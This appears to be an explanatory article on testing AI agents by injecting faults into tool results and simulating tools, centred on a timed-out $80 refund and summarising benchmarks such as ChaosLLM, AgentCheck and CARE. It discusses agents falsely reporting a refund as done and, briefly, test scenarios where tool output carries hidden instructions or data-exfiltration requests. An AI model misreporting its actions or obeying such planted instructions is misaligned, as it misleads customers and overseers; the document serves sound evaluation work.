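# Forcing rare tool results in tests of AI agents: injected faults and simulated tool responses

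## What is a tool-result branch, and why do ordinary tests miss the rare ones?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search a database, run a command, send an email or move money. The model only writes text, including requests to call tools. Each call returns a tool result, which may be data, an acknowledgement or an error, and the agent's next step depends on it. Some tool results are so rare that developers almost never see them when testing an agent on typical tasks. Evaluators therefore force these results, either by altering what a real tool returns or by having a program or a second language model respond in the tool's place.

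### The agent loop and a refund that times out

An agent works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary program code around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, which can take hundreds of calls.

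Once a run has started, the model's information about the outside world comes from the text that the harness appends. If that text is an error message, the model has that message and whatever further calls return.

For example, a customer asks a shop's AI agent for an $80 refund on a broken lamp. The agent looks up the order, finds that the shop's policy allows a refund, and calls the `issue_refund` tool. The harness waits thirty seconds, receives nothing, and appends a message that the request timed out. The call is not safe to repeat, because every call that gets through sends another $80. The agent may retry it, check the refund's status with a second tool, or tell the customer that the refund is done.

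The timeout does not show whether the money moved. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payments company Stripe, lists the points at which a call between two computers can fail. The connection may never open, the server may fail partway through the work, or the server may finish but lose the connection before reporting back. A client that never connected can safely try again, but one whose connection broke midway usually cannot determine whether a retry is safe. Stripe's current developer guide, *Advanced error handling*, adds that reconnecting does not show whether the original request succeeded.

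There is also the possibility that the request is still running when the client stops waiting. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how agents decide about retries, point out that a retry completes the task if the first call never ran and creates a duplicate if it finished or is still under way. For the refund, the possibilities work out like this:

| What happened to the first call | Agent retries at once | Agent checks, and retries if no refund shows | Agent says the refund is done |
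|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | One refund | One refund | No refund, and a false statement |
| It ran, and the reply got lost | Two refunds | One refund, if the status is up to date | One refund, and a lucky guess |
| It is still running and will finish | Two refunds | Two refunds, if the check comes too early | One refund later, and a premature statement |

Checking first is the best of these policies, but it still fails in the last row. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this failure is unavoidable for a tool without further protection. A policy that always gets the task done when the first call never ran has to call again at some point, say within ten minutes. But the first call may only be slow, and may run after those ten minutes plus the time the status page needs to update. Until then the agent observes exactly what it would if the call had never run, so it calls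 again and the customer receives $160. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest time a request can take to run.

Payment companies deal with this on the tool's side. The client sends an idempotency key, which uniquely identifies the operation, so the server can recognise a repeated request and return the first result without paying again. Li's simulated refund tool is safe to repeat even without a key. `issue_refund` in the example has neither protection, so an agent that checks and finds no refund may still have to wait or pass the case to a human.

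A *tool-result branch* is a point where the correct next step depends on the tool's result, together with the path that follows. The call to `issue_refund` creates several. If it returns a confirmation, the agent should tell the customer. If it returns an error stating that the shop has already refunded the order, the agent should explain that. If it times out, the agent should check whether the refund went through. A confirmation with a different reference number doesn't create a new branch, because the correct next step is the same.

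### Branches in code and decisions of the model

The harness may handle part of the response to a timeout. For example, a developer can write code that retries any timed-out call twice before passing the error to the model. With `issue_refund`, this could pay the customer three times. The check for a timeout is a branch in the programmer's sense, a condition with a true and a false outcome, and standard coverage tools record which outcomes a test suite has exercised.

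In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) used such tools on ten popular open-source agent systems, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. They ran the developers' own test suites and focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, which they found by tracing that output through each program. On average, the suites exercised 41.18% of the branches in this code, ranging from 6.73% for RD-Agent to 83.09% for Kimi Code.

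To find out which branches the tests missed, Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 branch conditions, and two annotators sorted them by purpose. The tests fully covered 25.57% of the conditions, meaning they produced every possible outcome for each, and produced no outcome for 49.86%.

| Purpose of the condition | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool actions | 63 of 165 | 38.18% |
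| Handling observation feedback | 16 of 87 | 18.39% |
| Error recovery | 9 of 51 | 17.65% |

Code that handles the model's requested tool actions is fully covered about twice as often as code that handles what the agent observes afterwards. The gap is too wide for sampling to explain, though the last two rows are too close and too small to rank. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because a tool call follows an explicit schema, so a developer can easily write valid examples and vary them. Feedback and recovery depend on what has already happened in the run, so a test has to rebuild that history first.

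Coverage also somewhat overstates how well these suites test the code, since a test can execute a line without checking what it does. When the researchers planted small artificial bugs in the model-dependent code, the developers' tests caught 33.60% of them on average. A test generator that the same team built also found 88 real, previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 69.

Even if the shop's developers fix all this and reach 100%, they still won't know what their agent does after a timeout. Test suites of this kind rely heavily on mocks, which are scripted stand-ins for the model and other components, so they test how the harness handles a scripted reply. Whether the real model retries or checks depends on its weights and the full text of the prompt rather than on a line of code, and it can differ between two runs of the same task.

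In the technical report *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026), an independent researcher, tries to count these decisions in a similar way. Classic coverage divides what the tests exercised by a total read off the source code. Bhardwaj counts the distinct decision paths an agent took, meaning its sequences of actions and tools, and divides by an estimate of how many are feasible, since in general nobody can compute the true number. One of his estimators comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey missed. With *d* distinct paths, of which *f₁* occurred once and *f₂* twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f₁*²/(2*f₂*). If 200 runs show 40 paths, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is 40 + 144/12 = 52, and coverage is about 77%.

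The formula gives a number of missing paths but doesn't identify them. A worse problem for testing rare tool results is that a decision path, under this definition, records which tool the agent called but not what the tool returned. A run in which the refund succeeds and the agent reports success has the same path as a run in which the refund times out and the agent still reports success. Bhardwaj's separate measure of state coverage can include tool outputs, but it also has no natural total and relies on a constant that the tester calibrates. For rare tool results, it seems more useful to name the branch in advance and make sure a run reaches it.

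### How many runs a rare result takes

Suppose each tool call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a particular result, independently of the other calls. If a team runs its agent 200 times with 10 calls per run, the probability that the result never occurs in those 2,000 calls is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. On average, the team sees the result twice, which is hardly enough to judge how the agent handles it. To expect 30 cases, the team needs 30,000 calls, or 3,000 runs.

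Even thirty occurrences are a small sample, because an agent that handles all of them correctly could still have an error rate as high as 9.5% on that branch (the upper 95% confidence limit).

The odds are worse for the refund agent, because perhaps one call in ten goes to `issue_refund`. If the rate of one in 1,000 applies to that call, 200 runs give only 200 chances to see the timeout and have about an 82% chance of missing it. Collecting 30 cases would take about 30,000 runs. Real failures also tend to cluster, as when a service is down for an hour, which makes a given week of testing more likely to contain none.

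Cost limits repeated testing in some cases but not others. Bhardwaj puts a complex run of an agent on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so 3,000 runs would cost $15,000 to $45,000. His own 7,605 trials cost $227. At that price, a team could run its agent a few thousand times and wait for rare tool results to occur.

Repeating a test may not help, because the test environment may be unable to produce the rare result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises several common tool-use benchmarks for reporting single-run success under idealized conditions, and notes that τ-bench, which repeats its tasks to measure consistency, injects no faults. If a test environment's payment service always answers, the agent will never encounter a timeout from it, however many times the test runs.

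Tool failure rates vary widely. In *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the model Sonnet 4.5 made 1,170 tool calls and met 4 observed failures of any kind, about one in 290. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which sets agents investment-banking work, reports errors in 11.0% of terminal commands, 5.2% of calls to a tool for company filings, and 0.3% of file operations. These counts include failures that the agent causes by misusing a tool, which are common in ordinary testing. Some live services also produce other errors without fault injection. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs on production tool servers and gets real rate limits and mismatched data formats from them.

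A team can therefore find out whether its agent copes with a failed terminal command just by running the agent. Forcing a result is useful when the team needs a specific one, such as a timeout on a payment that went through. A live server may eventually produce that result, but the evaluator cannot choose which call it happens on and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the payment was made.

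### From broken servers to forced tool results

Software engineers had this problem long before language models, because code that handles failures runs only when something fails. They addressed it with fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose and watching what happens. Around 2010 Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down servers in its live service at random, so that its engineers had to design services that could survive the loss. Running such experiments on live systems became known as chaos engineering. By 2016 there was enough research on software fault injection for Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira to survey it in *ACM Computing Surveys*.

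*ChaosLLM*, a short 2025 workshop paper by Iannillo, applies the idea to agents that call tools. Iannillo observes that older methods disrupt virtual machines, containers or network links, which is too coarse to reach an agent's control flow. Tests of agents need to disrupt individual tool calls instead. Programmers also normally fix a web service's response to a lost server in code, whereas an agent generates its response afresh in each run. One forced timeout is therefore only one sample of what the agent might do, so the evaluator has to force it many times.

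One way to force a result is to alter a real response. Iannillo puts a thin layer of code between the agent and the tool, leaving the agent's prompts and control loop unchanged. The layer can refuse a call, delay it, never return, or change the tool's real output. For the refund, such a layer could let a test copy of the payment system process the $80, then discard the confirmation and return a timeout. It could also drop the request before it reaches the payment system and return the same timeout. The agent reads the same text in both cases, but the evaluator knows whether the refund was processed. A written fault plan specifies which fault to apply to which call.

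The other way is to simulate the tool instead of using a real payment system. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), deterministic programs answer the agent's calls and produce faults according to a plan, and an episode replays exactly when given the same random seed. A simulated payment service can keep its refunds in a list in memory, and the evaluator can start it in any state, including ones that would be hard or reckless to set up in a real system. A language model can also simulate the tool and answer calls for which no programmer prepared a reply.

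An altered response keeps the real tool's format, identifiers and records except where the fault changes them, but the evaluator needs a working tool and a copy that is safe to break. Simulation needs neither, but everything in the response then depends on the simulator, including the reference number and date on the refund. If the scenario does not specify these details, they have to be made up.

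Evaluators can combine fault injection with simulated tools. Li's sandbox has six simulated services with a fault injector at their boundary. The agent receives exactly the same bytes whether a request times out before or after the service acts, and a ledger hidden from the agent records whether the action took place.

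## How does a fault plan make a chosen tool result occur?

An interception layer, which is code between the agent and its tools, checks every call against the fault plan. When a call matches, the layer changes the response.

### One call through the interception layer

Iannillo's ChaosLLM so far works only with agents built on the LangChain framework. A follow-up program, MCP-Injector, works with any agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for calling tools on separate servers. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), the agent connects to MCP-Injector as if it were the tool server, and MCP-Injector forwards the agent's calls to the real server.

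For the call to `issue_refund`, such a layer goes through six steps:

1. Match the call. The layer compares the tool's name and arguments with the plan. A call to look up the order doesn't match, so it goes straight to the tool.
2. Test the trigger. The plan may apply to the first matching call, to all of them, or to a random share.
3. Run or suppress the real tool. The layer either forwards the call to a test copy of the payment system, which refunds the $80, or holds it back.
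4. Alter the response. The layer discards any confirmation and puts a timeout in its place.
5. Log the change, including the original response, the altered one and the rule that applied.
6. Return the altered response to the agent.

Many injectors make the choice in step 3 for the evaluator. MCP-Injector forwards the call when it corrupts a response, but it produces an error message or an endless hang without contacting the server. Similarly, the injector in *ReliabilityBench* returns an error message without running the tool for faults that the paper classes as recoverable, and for all others it runs the tool and modifies the output. With either injector, an error message means that the tool did not run. Unless a long delay outlasts the harness's timer, a refund agent tested this way meets only the harmless case, in which a retry pays the customer once.

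The agent must not have access to the log in step 5. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect faults in agent runs, writes each fault to a record separate from the trace that the detector reads.

In step 6, the response goes to the harness before it goes to the model. If the harness automatically retries timed-out calls and the plan injects a fault into only one call, the retry succeeds and the model never receives the timeout message.

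### A fault plan for the refund

The plan for a timeout on a refund that went through could look like this:

```yaml
target_tool: issue_refund
matching_arguments: {order_id: "L-2207", amount_usd: 80}
occurrence: 1
fault_type: timeout
persistence: once
real_effect: committed
seed: 41
```

The plan matches on the call's arguments, so the fault doesn't affect refunds on other orders. The occurrence number counts matching calls, so this plan applies the fault to the first attempt, and a retry is occurrence 2.

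The fault's persistence determines whether that retry also times out. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which recur on every matching call, transient ones, which affect a single call, and intermittent ones, which come and go. With `persistence: once`, the agent's retry returns a confirmation. With a permanent fault, the retry times out too. Because `real_effect` is `committed`, each attempt still moves money, so an agent that tries three times pays out $240 and receives a timeout each time.

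Every fault in ChaosLLM lasted for the whole run, so no retry could succeed. Iannillo named schedules that change over time as a high priority, and MCP-Injector has them. Transient and intermittent faults had 8.75% of the weight when MCP-Injector drew a fault, but they made up only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired. A permanent fault fires again on every later call, while a transient one fires once, and the released code also triggers intermittent faults less often than its authors' formula intended. The MCP-Injector experiment therefore can't show how agents cope with faults that go away.

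The seed sets the random number generator, so the same random choices recur when someone repeats the test. It matters when the layer picks a call at random or changes a random character in a response. It has no effect in the refund plan, which makes no random choices. The seed controls the faults but not the agent's behaviour, and Iannillo and colleagues report that their full runs don't reproduce exactly.

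### A timeout before the commit and a timeout after it

The tool commits when it makes its change permanent, which here is when the $80 leaves the account. Changing `real_effect` from `committed` to `suppressed` produces a different fault with the same timeout message. The first call then makes no payment, so a retry pays the customer once instead of twice.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, treats a system crash before a change takes effect and a response lost after the change as separate fault classes, and looks for different damage in each. For the crashes, Xu counted runs in which the agent's software reported completion although nothing had changed. For the lost responses, Xu counted repeated changes. The target system kept its own record of every change, which Xu could compare with the agent software's log.

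Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of the software that sends an agent's tool calls. No language model ran during these trials, so the results concern the software and not a model's judgement. In 100 trials with a lost or delayed response, each of three simple versions repeated the change 66 times, and a version with full safeguards never repeated it.

The type of change determined whether the simple versions repeated it. They repeated it in all 66 trials that added an alert or updated a ticket, and in none of the 34 that moved a case from one state to the next, because there the target checked the case's current state and rejected the second request. An evaluator who injects a timeout into a tool with such a check will never see a duplicate, however carelessly the agent retries.

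Xu also tested a version that used idempotency keys but didn't consult the target after a failure. On Linux, it repeated no changes in 100 trials, but in all 100 it couldn't determine whether the change had happened. In a shop, this version would protect the customer from paying twice, but the agent couldn't reliably tell them whether the payment had gone through.

### Which faults a plan can contain

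A loud fault is one that the agent can read directly from the response, such as an error code. A silent fault is a well-formed response that is false, out of date or incomplete and carries no error signal. The main types look like this for the refund agent:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Does the real tool run? | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A message that no response arrived | Either way; the plan has to specify it | Loud |
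| Missing tool | An error that `issue_refund` is unavailable | No | Loud |
| Malformed output | An order record that breaks off halfway | Yes | Loud |
| Changed schema | A field `total` where the tool's description promises `price` | Yes | Visible, but without an error |
| Partial result | Three of the customer's five orders | Yes | Silent, unless a notice mentions the rest |
| Stale value | A refund status from before the payment | Yes, or the layer returns a saved copy | Silent |
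| Plausible wrong value | A lamp price of $60 instead of $80 | Yes | Silent |
| False acknowledgement of a write | "Refund issued", although no money moved | No | Silent |

A fault plan that calls for a wrong value should state how wrong the value is, because that affects how hard the fault is to notice. ChaosLLM had two ways of making a value wrong. One scrambled the tool's output, and the other nudged a number by a random offset or changed a single character. Iannillo gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and ran each combination three times, for 45 runs per fault. The models reached the right answer in 37 runs with scrambled output, 20 with nudged output, and all 45 when the tool was only slow.

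When a fault plan injects a stale value, the rest of the response affects whether the agent can detect it. In one scenario from AgentCheck, a testing tool by Mazumder and Lia (2026), the agent has to find India's current population. The injector replaces the 2024 figure with the one from the 2011 census but leaves the year in the response, so an attentive agent can notice that the figure is old. Without the year, the test would be much harder and perhaps unfair.

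A false acknowledgement is easy to produce because the layer only has to block the call and return a saved confirmation, though neither MCP-Injector nor AgentCheck lists it as a separate fault. Keeping later responses consistent with the false confirmation takes more work. If the agent then checks the refund's status with a second tool, the response will correctly show no refund. An evaluator who wants the agent to be able to discover the problem can leave that response unchanged. Otherwise, the plan needs a second rule to change it.

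A write can also partly succeed. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool use through written policies, includes a partial write, in which the tool makes only some of the changes and then returns an error. For the shop, the payment system might send the money but fail to mark the order as refunded. A plan whose `real_effect` can only be `committed` or `suppressed` can't describe this case, so `real_effect` would need to list the changes that go through.

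Iannillo and colleagues studied which faults people report by having a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP tools. Of the 14,829 threads that described a failure, 70% concerned an explicit error and 13% concerned well-formed but wrong output. These are shares of reports, not of tool calls, and the researchers note that such reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. Silent faults are probably under-represented too, because someone has to notice a wrong value before reporting it.

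### Targeted triggers and random injection

The refund plan has a targeted trigger, which selects one call. Random injection instead gives every eligible tool step the same probability λ of a fault. If a task has *n* eligible steps and the draws are independent, the probability of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and eight steps, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

At the same λ, a two-step task has a 19% chance of at least one fault, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. If an agent does worse on long tasks under random injection, the cause may be the number of faults rather than how it handles each one. About 19% of the eight-step runs also contain two or more faults, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the agent's mistake. Retries add steps, and each can introduce a new fault.

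Random injection is inefficient when the evaluator wants a particular result. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the injector chooses among seven fault types with equal probability. The first call to `issue_refund` then times out in one run out of 70, so collecting 30 cases takes about 2,100 runs. A targeted trigger takes 30 runs, as long as the agent calls the tool in every run. Random injection is useful for producing faults in places that nobody thought to target, and for averaging over many of them.

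A written fault plan can also be random. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* defines its faults in a configuration file with a seed and two profiles. The mild profile gives each call a 3% chance of a timeout, 5% of a temporary error, 1% of a rate limit, 2% of corrupt output and 1% of a partial write, about 12% altogether. Individual tools can have their own rates, and the harness logs every fault.

Random faults can make comparisons between systems unfair, because one system may get easier faults than another. Babu and Agrawal (2026) tried to prevent this with deterministic schedules in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. They compared five ways of handling tool failures, from a fixed workflow with no recovery to their own "self-healing" system, which diagnoses the failure and picks a matching repair. The benchmark had 100 synthetic tasks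 and seven fault types, with λ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1.

Whether a fault occurs at a given step depends on a seed computed from the task, the method, the trial's seed, the recovery attempt, the step number and λ, so repeating a run reproduces its faults. Different tasks get different faults. All methods use the same set of trial seeds, which Babu and Agrawal describe as matched fault conditions.

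But the seed also depends on the method, so two methods can get different faults on the same step of the same task. In one experiment, Babu and Agrawal replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones. Five of the six methods had no check that could catch these and recovered from none of them, so they should have failed equally often under identical faults. Their rates of undetected wrong answers ranged from 13.2% to 17.6%, which suggests that the faults differed.

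The main result still holds. Over 1,800 runs per method, the self-healing system completed 98.8% of tasks and simple retrying completed 94.5%, a gap too large for uneven draws to explain. The other two strategies with recovery completed 94.1% and 93.8%, close enough to simple retrying that uneven draws could easily explain the differences.

Leaving the method out of the seed would keep the faults aligned across agents only while they make the same calls. In MCP-Injector, the faults depend on the seed and on the agent's history of tool calls, so an agent that makes one extra lookup can get different faults from then on. Tying each random draw to the tool, its arguments and the occurrence number would keep the faults aligned for longer. The random schedule would then be close to an automatically generated list of targeted triggers.

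### Record and replay

Even with a targeted fault, two runs can differ because the tools return different data, such as when a search tool finds a new page. To address this, AgentCheck first runs the agent on its real tools and saves every response, indexed by the tool, the arguments and the position of the call. It then reruns the agent on the same task and answers its tool calls from the saved responses, but changes one of them. The evaluator can add a safeguard and run the agent a third time with the same fault to see whether the failure disappears.

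The recording only covers calls that the agent made in the clean run. After a fault, the agent will often make a different call, such as checking a refund's status. The recording has no response for that call, so AgentCheck sends it to the real tool.

For tools that only read, this is mostly harmless. For tools that change things, it mixes two states of the world. In the clean run the agent called `issue_refund`, and the test payment system paid $80. In the second run AgentCheck replaces that confirmation with a timeout, and the agent's next call goes to the live system. What the agent finds there depends on what the evaluator did between the runs:

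| Test system before the second run | Agent checks the status | Agent retries at once |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | It finds the refund from the clean run | A second $80 goes out |
| Reset to the start | It finds no refund | One refund goes out |

So the same injected timeout acts as a timeout after the commit in one case and before it in the other. A reset also removes records created in earlier steps. If the agent opened a support ticket before the refund, the second run returns the saved ticket number, but the ticket no longer exists in the live system, so a lookup will fail for a reason unrelated to the fault.

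One remedy is to save a snapshot of the test system just before the disturbed call, restore it when the agent diverges, and then apply or withhold the refund as the plan requires. Mazumder and Lia advise using AgentCheck's live mode with read-only or sandboxed tools, because the clean run makes real calls. A sandbox protects real customers but doesn't remove the mismatch.

Their published scores avoid the problem because every agent got the same fixed responses. The suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types concern tool execution (timeout, server error, denied permission, changed schema), and four concern data quality (stale data, contradictory sources, an answer to a different question, an empty result). The other four are attacks, where a tool's output or description contains hidden instructions, a false claim or a request to send data to an outsider.

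| Agent | Tool execution (of 40) | Data quality (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calling | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, alternating reasoning and action | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on data quality, where the faults are silent. Mazumder and Lia wrote these scenarios themselves and ask readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis. Most of the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the totals are a poor guide to current frontier models.

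Mazumder and Lia then tried safeguards on Llama, the weakest agent. One was a wrapper that catches an error and repeats the call before the agent reads anything. It raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. On stale data, the score went from 4 to 3, and none of the other safeguards raised it above 4. A stale response contains no error, so the wrapper doesn't repeat the call.

The improvement on timeouts depends on AgentCheck disturbing only one call, so that a repeated call always gets through. That is realistic for a brief network problem. But the wrapper also raised the score on denied permissions from 3 to 10, and a real server that refuses permission will normally refuse it again a second later. The perfect score also comes from the wrapper, since Llama no longer receives the timeout and its own handling of timeouts has not improved. If the same wrapper were used around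 `issue_refund`, it would pay the customer twice whenever the timeout came after the refund was committed.

The fall from 4 to 3 on stale data is probably noise. Llama without safeguards passed 5 of 10 permission scenarios in the main comparison but only 3 of 10 in the later experiment, although no outcomes changed when Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 scenarios.

### Why each faulted run needs a clean run

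A clean run is a run of the same task by the same agent without the fault. When an agent fails with the fault injected, the evaluator needs a clean run to tell whether the agent mishandled the fault or would have failed anyway.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran seven models on tasks with simulated tools. In the faulted runs, he changed one argument of the first tool call to a wrong but valid value. For example, he changed London to Manchester, so the agent received the weather for the wrong city. He paired each faulted run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, for a total of 1,085 pairs.

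| | Wrong with the fault | Right with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the clean run | 522 | 47 |
| Right in the clean run | 286 | 230 |

The fault raised the share of runs that ended in a wrong answer by 22 percentage points, from 52.4% of clean runs to 74.5% of faulted runs.

In 47 pairs, the agent succeeded only with the fault. Asking about the wrong city can hardly have helped, so these pairs reflect the agent's variation from run to run. That variation must also explain some of the 286 pairs in which the agent succeeded only without the fault. Because a single pair can mislead, it is better to test one important branch, such as the refund timeout, by comparing failure rates over many runs with the fault and many without it.

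Clean runs also help reveal false robustness, where a fault appears to have no effect because the model never calls the faulty tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same error rate in Gurram's clean runs (94.9%) as in the faulted ones (95.4%), but it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so the fault couldn't occur in those. In ChaosLLM, models still answered correctly in 15 of the 45 runs with a hanging tool, and in all 15 they had solved the task without calling that tool.

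The interception layer might itself disturb the agent, for example by slowing every call. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran each task without the layer, with a layer that passed everything through unchanged, and with a layer that injected faults. They found no significant difference between the first two, and measured the effect of the faults against the pass-through runs.

Some faults can be defined only by comparison with a clean run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* includes a fault that sends a call to the wrong tool and another that alters a tool's output. Neither fault necessarily leaves an error in the record, so the benchmark identifies them by how the run differs from the clean one. For the first fault to be detectable, the wrong tool must also behave differently from the right one.

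Both runs have to start from the same state. If the test system still holds the clean run's $80 refund when the next run starts, the agent may find on its first lookup that the shop has already refunded the order. It will then correctly skip the call to `issue_refund`, so the planned timeout won't occur.

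## How do evaluators know that the branch was reached?

A fault plan only takes effect if the agent makes the call that the plan targets. Suppose `issue_refund` times out, and the plan then makes the shop's refund-status tool return an error. The agent should respond to that error by passing the case to a human. If it instead tells the customer "your refund is on its way" without checking the refund's status, it never receives the error. Evaluators then learn nothing from the run about how the agent handles a broken status tool, even though the list of tests includes that case.

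A run reaches a branch when the agent receives the tool result that triggers it. The best evidence of this is the text of the altered result in the prompt that the harness sent to the model. Neither the fault plan nor a log entry showing that the fault fired is enough, because a harness that retries failed calls may not pass the altered result on to the model.

### How often planned faults fire

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planned one fault per run in multi-step tasks such as booking travel or trading shares, and counted how often the fault fired. Timeouts fired in 99% of runs and corrupted values in 97%. Once a run had passed a set step, these faults could apply to whatever tool the agent called next.

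The other two faults fired only when the agent called a particular tool. The missing-tool fault fired in 71% of runs and the renamed-argument fault in 74%, although Kraishan had picked the targeted tool from the benchmark's reference solution. He excluded the runs in which the fault never fired, which left 1,694 of 1,920.

Before collecting data, Kraishan tested the injection layer on every task and confirmed that each type of fault fired exactly once, no earlier than planned. The missed faults therefore more likely came from the agents' choices than from a broken layer. Some runs may also have ended too soon for the fault to fire, because Kraishan stopped each one after 15 tool calls, and 27% of all trials hit that limit.

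An evaluator can make the fault fire more often by letting it hit any tool call, but in the refund example the timeout would then often hit the order lookup, where a retry is harmless.

### The five links of a branch in CARE

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) set out in *CARE* what has to happen for a run to reach a branch. Most of them work at Keeta, the Chinese company Meituan's international food-delivery service, with co-authors at the University of Melbourne and Fudan University. CARE is their system for training a customer-service model on its own mistakes. Each new version of the model goes through a simulated test of 559 cases before it serves customers. Customers rated the two latest versions about as highly as GPT-5.4, which the new versions are meant to replace.

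In the paper's worked example, a customer writes that an order hasn't arrived. The correct reply depends on the order record, which may show that the order is still on its way or that it was delivered. Two test cases can be identical except for this status. If the company's policy treats the two situations differently, an agent that gives every such customer the same answer can't pass both.

For the disputed delivery, Jiang and colleagues divide the branch into five links:

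| Link | Where it sits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable state | The starting state of the simulated business system | The order has the status "delivered" |
| Observable signal | The result of the agent's query | The agent receives "delivered"; the customer learns it only from the agent or from a card on the screen |
| User reaction | A reply that stays locked until the customer has learned the status | "I received nothing" |
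| Agent decision | The agent's own behaviour, which the pass rule checks | Whether the agent looks up the order before answering, and how it handles the dispute |
| Post-run evidence | The transcript and a log of the system's state | The query and its result, the agent's statements, and any action with the change it made |

In a run that reaches the branch, the agent looks up the order, receives "delivered" and tells the customer. This triggers the customer's reply that nothing came, and the agent then has to deal with the dispute.

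If any link is missing, the test list can contain a branch that no run has tested. If the starting state is wrong, the query returns "on its way" and the agent faces the other case. If the customer's reaction isn't fixed, the simulated customer may open with "your system says delivered, but I got nothing", and the agent learns the status without looking it up. If the log omits the query, evaluators can't tell whether the agent acted on the record or guessed.

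Reaching a branch in this sense takes more than delivering the tool result. If an agent looks up the order and immediately transfers the customer to a human, it has received the status "delivered", but the dispute never comes up. The first two links are enough to trigger a branch that depends only on a tool result, such as the timed-out refund, but evaluators still need the last two to judge what the agent did.

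### Who has access to what

CARE's test software never passes the whole case to any one component. An orchestrator, which is the program that runs the conversation, splits the case into four parts:

| Role | Has access to | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| User simulator, a language model playing the customer | The customer's goal and starting knowledge, and reactions as they unlock | The business state, the branch under test, the pass rule |
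| System simulator | The full business state and scheduled events | What the agent is supposed to do |
| Agent | Its policy, tools and instructions, the customer's messages, and query results | Any other part of the business state, the pass rule |
| Assessor | The branch, the pass rule and, after the run, all the records | Any means of influencing the run |

Without this separation, the simulators could produce the expected result themselves. A user simulator with access to the order record might mention the status before the agent has looked it up. A system simulator with access to the pass rule might move the order along the expected path, so that the agent passes without doing anything.

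Some evaluators tell the simulated user not to reveal what is being tested, instead of keeping that information from it. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 101 command-line tasks in which a language model plays the user. This model receives the whole script at the start, including the behaviour that each part tests for, and is instructed not to hint at it. Another model then audits the transcripts for leaks. In the four configurations reported in detail, 97% to 100% of the audited sessions passed the check for early disclosure. Leaks seem to have been rare, but this approach depends on the audit to catch them.

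### Only executed actions change the state

In CARE's test environment, the business state changes only when the system simulator executes an action or simulated time passes; queries don't change it. If the agent writes "I've refunded your order" without calling the refund tool, the simulated system contains no refund. Every request returns one of three outcomes: executed, rejected by a business rule, or failed for a technical reason.

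Scheduled events follow a virtual clock. For example, if a refund review takes a day, the orchestrator can move the clock forward by a day to complete it. These transitions are deterministic, so differences between repeated runs of a case come from the two language models that play the agent and the simulated customer.

This environment doesn't apply the same change twice when a request is repeated, so a careless retry of the refund leaves no duplicate. The same was true in Xu's trials with a target that rejected repeats. To catch the retry, an evaluator would have to look in the transcript or simulate a payment tool that does pay twice.

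### The three-part pass rule

In the CARE test, a run passes only if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent took the required steps in an acceptable order, such as looking up a fact before stating it. If several routes are legitimate, the rule accepts any of them.
2. The agent did nothing that the policy forbids, such as promising compensation that the policy doesn't allow or reporting an action that never happened.
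3. The final state of the business system meets the goal, whatever the agent claims about it.

The final state alone isn't enough, because an agent that reports a timed-out refund as done without checking still leaves the system in the right state if the refund happened to go through. That run fails the first condition if the condition requires a status check. Another agent might check the status, find no refund, promise to send one and end the conversation. It took the required step but fails the third condition because it never sent the refund.

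A run also fails if its records don't contain evidence that all three conditions hold. This rule is cautious, but a gap in the log can count against the agent.

Evaluators can use the rule to grade a run even if it misses the branch. An agent that tells the customer "your order was delivered" without looking it up fails, because it stated a fact it hadn't checked. This is useful because a careless agent can't avoid being graded by skipping the difficult part.

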